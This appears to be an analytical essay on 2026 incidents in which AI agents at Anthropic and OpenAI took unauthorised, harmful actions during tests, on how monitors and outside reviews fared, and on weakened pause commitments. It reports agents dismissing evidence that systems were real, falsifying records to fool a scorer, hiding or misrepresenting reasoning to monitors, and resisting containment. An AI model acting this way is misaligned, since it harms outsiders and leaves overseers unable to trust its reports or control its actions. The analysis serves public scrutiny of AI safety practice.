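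At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to its surroundings as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models recklessly pursued their task and dismissed good evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults before. In one case, a model talked itself into price-fixing in a business exercise. But its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, tried to hide what they did or pursued goals of their own, which makes these incidents less alarming than OpenAI's.

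A separate case also suggests that the set-up was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

### When a company has the accident it predicted

Both companies had warned that AI agents might escape control. Defenders can therefore say the incidents show that the companies were right about the danger, while critics can say the companies knew about it and let the incidents happen.

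Both are correct, because they are answering different questions. If a laboratory warns for years about a virus and then lets it escape, it was right about the virus, but its warnings are evidence that it saw the danger, which makes its failure to prepare harder to excuse. The failure is worse if the warning was specific and the precaution was cheap.

By that standard, OpenAI's failure was serious. Its staff had seen the warning signs about six weeks earlier, and it could have extended its existing monitoring to the evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. That is a lot across a whole company, but affordable for a hacking test in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the other safeguards.

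Anthropic could have checked that a test meant to have no internet access really had none, and it believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It would have been harder to predict how Claude would reason when told that a real network was simulated.

The companies' best defence is that they run these tests to find out what a model can do before deciding how to protect the public from it. A company that never tested for hacking might have had no incident to report and still released the same model to millions of customers. Judging companies by their number of incidents would therefore make the least careful ones look best. However, this defence doesn't justify the harm to outsiders, because companies should run even necessary tests where they can't affect the public.

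Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulated version of the worst incident. Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is a clear improvement but still a high rate. One kind of monitor Anthropic tried would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's other safeguards did better, and its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

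### What outsiders have been able to check

The companies themselves disclosed much of the evidence against them. OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible for the break-in after Hugging Face had already made it public, but said so the next day. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of, published a full record of the worst one, and urged other developers to search their own files.

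Both companies also let METR investigate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes much wider access that Anthropic granted in October. METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data.

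The companies kept some control over what METR could publish:

| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents (METR) | Their best internal models and non-public information | Withdraw without explanation, or remove its own confidential information |
| The Hugging Face attack (METR) | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over six days at OpenAI | Remove non-public information |
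| Misalignment at Anthropic (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or remove any part of it |
| Automated research at Anthropic (METR) | The private risk report and extensive other data | Remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic did not use its veto or remove anything from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR also says that it needs good relations with the companies, and that in its review of the four companies it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions. But a company can refuse to let inspectors in, which gives it some influence over them even if it never complains about what they write.

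### Did they keep their commitments?

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if the company's progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant yet.

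The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic promises to report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals are not binding.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards. For the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Kaplan told TIME that stopping "wouldn't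 actually help anyone" (Futurism). According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic may be right that a pause on its own would achieve little, but a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. Anthropic could see this in 2023. It recognised that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. They were not, so under the old policy Anthropic might soon have had to stop. It removed the obligation to pause before that happened.

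Anthropic did keep the parts of the policy that it could carry out. In May 2025 it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. It could also have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose.

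The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, a step close to what Anthropic had stopped promising. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models because of that model's hacking ability. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

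OpenAI says the new security work came at "great cost" to its research, a claim outsiders can't easily check. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays, which may well have cost more.

Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure. Several of OpenAI's senior safety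 staff had recently left, and Freedman believed more researchers would have followed without a pause.

The August pause is the best evidence that a frontier company will make a real sacrifice for safety. It is weaker evidence of foresight, because OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked another company. The decision on Astra is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on a threshold it had set in advance and before anyone had reported harm from that model. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, and could make the rules stricter or looser. The Index's reviewers want it to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers.

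METR's November review shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule based on that threshold gives the company considerable discretion.

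### Staff who doubt that the newest models are safe

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared executives would put profit first.

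An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training, that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pre-training a recent model.

Mills had more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom worked outside the two companies. Their accounts are enough to show a serious disagreement, but not how many employees share the doubts. They also count partly in the companies' favour, because the companies had models far more powerful than anything they sold and had not released them. The employees mainly feared what their employers would do next.

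OpenAI's new monitoring depends partly on reading a model's reasoning, but Mills' sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people watching. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the agents' records it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but human investigators had to use the same records.

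Some people at the companies think the solution is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would put the models out of reach of most criminals, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI had built only for its own researchers.
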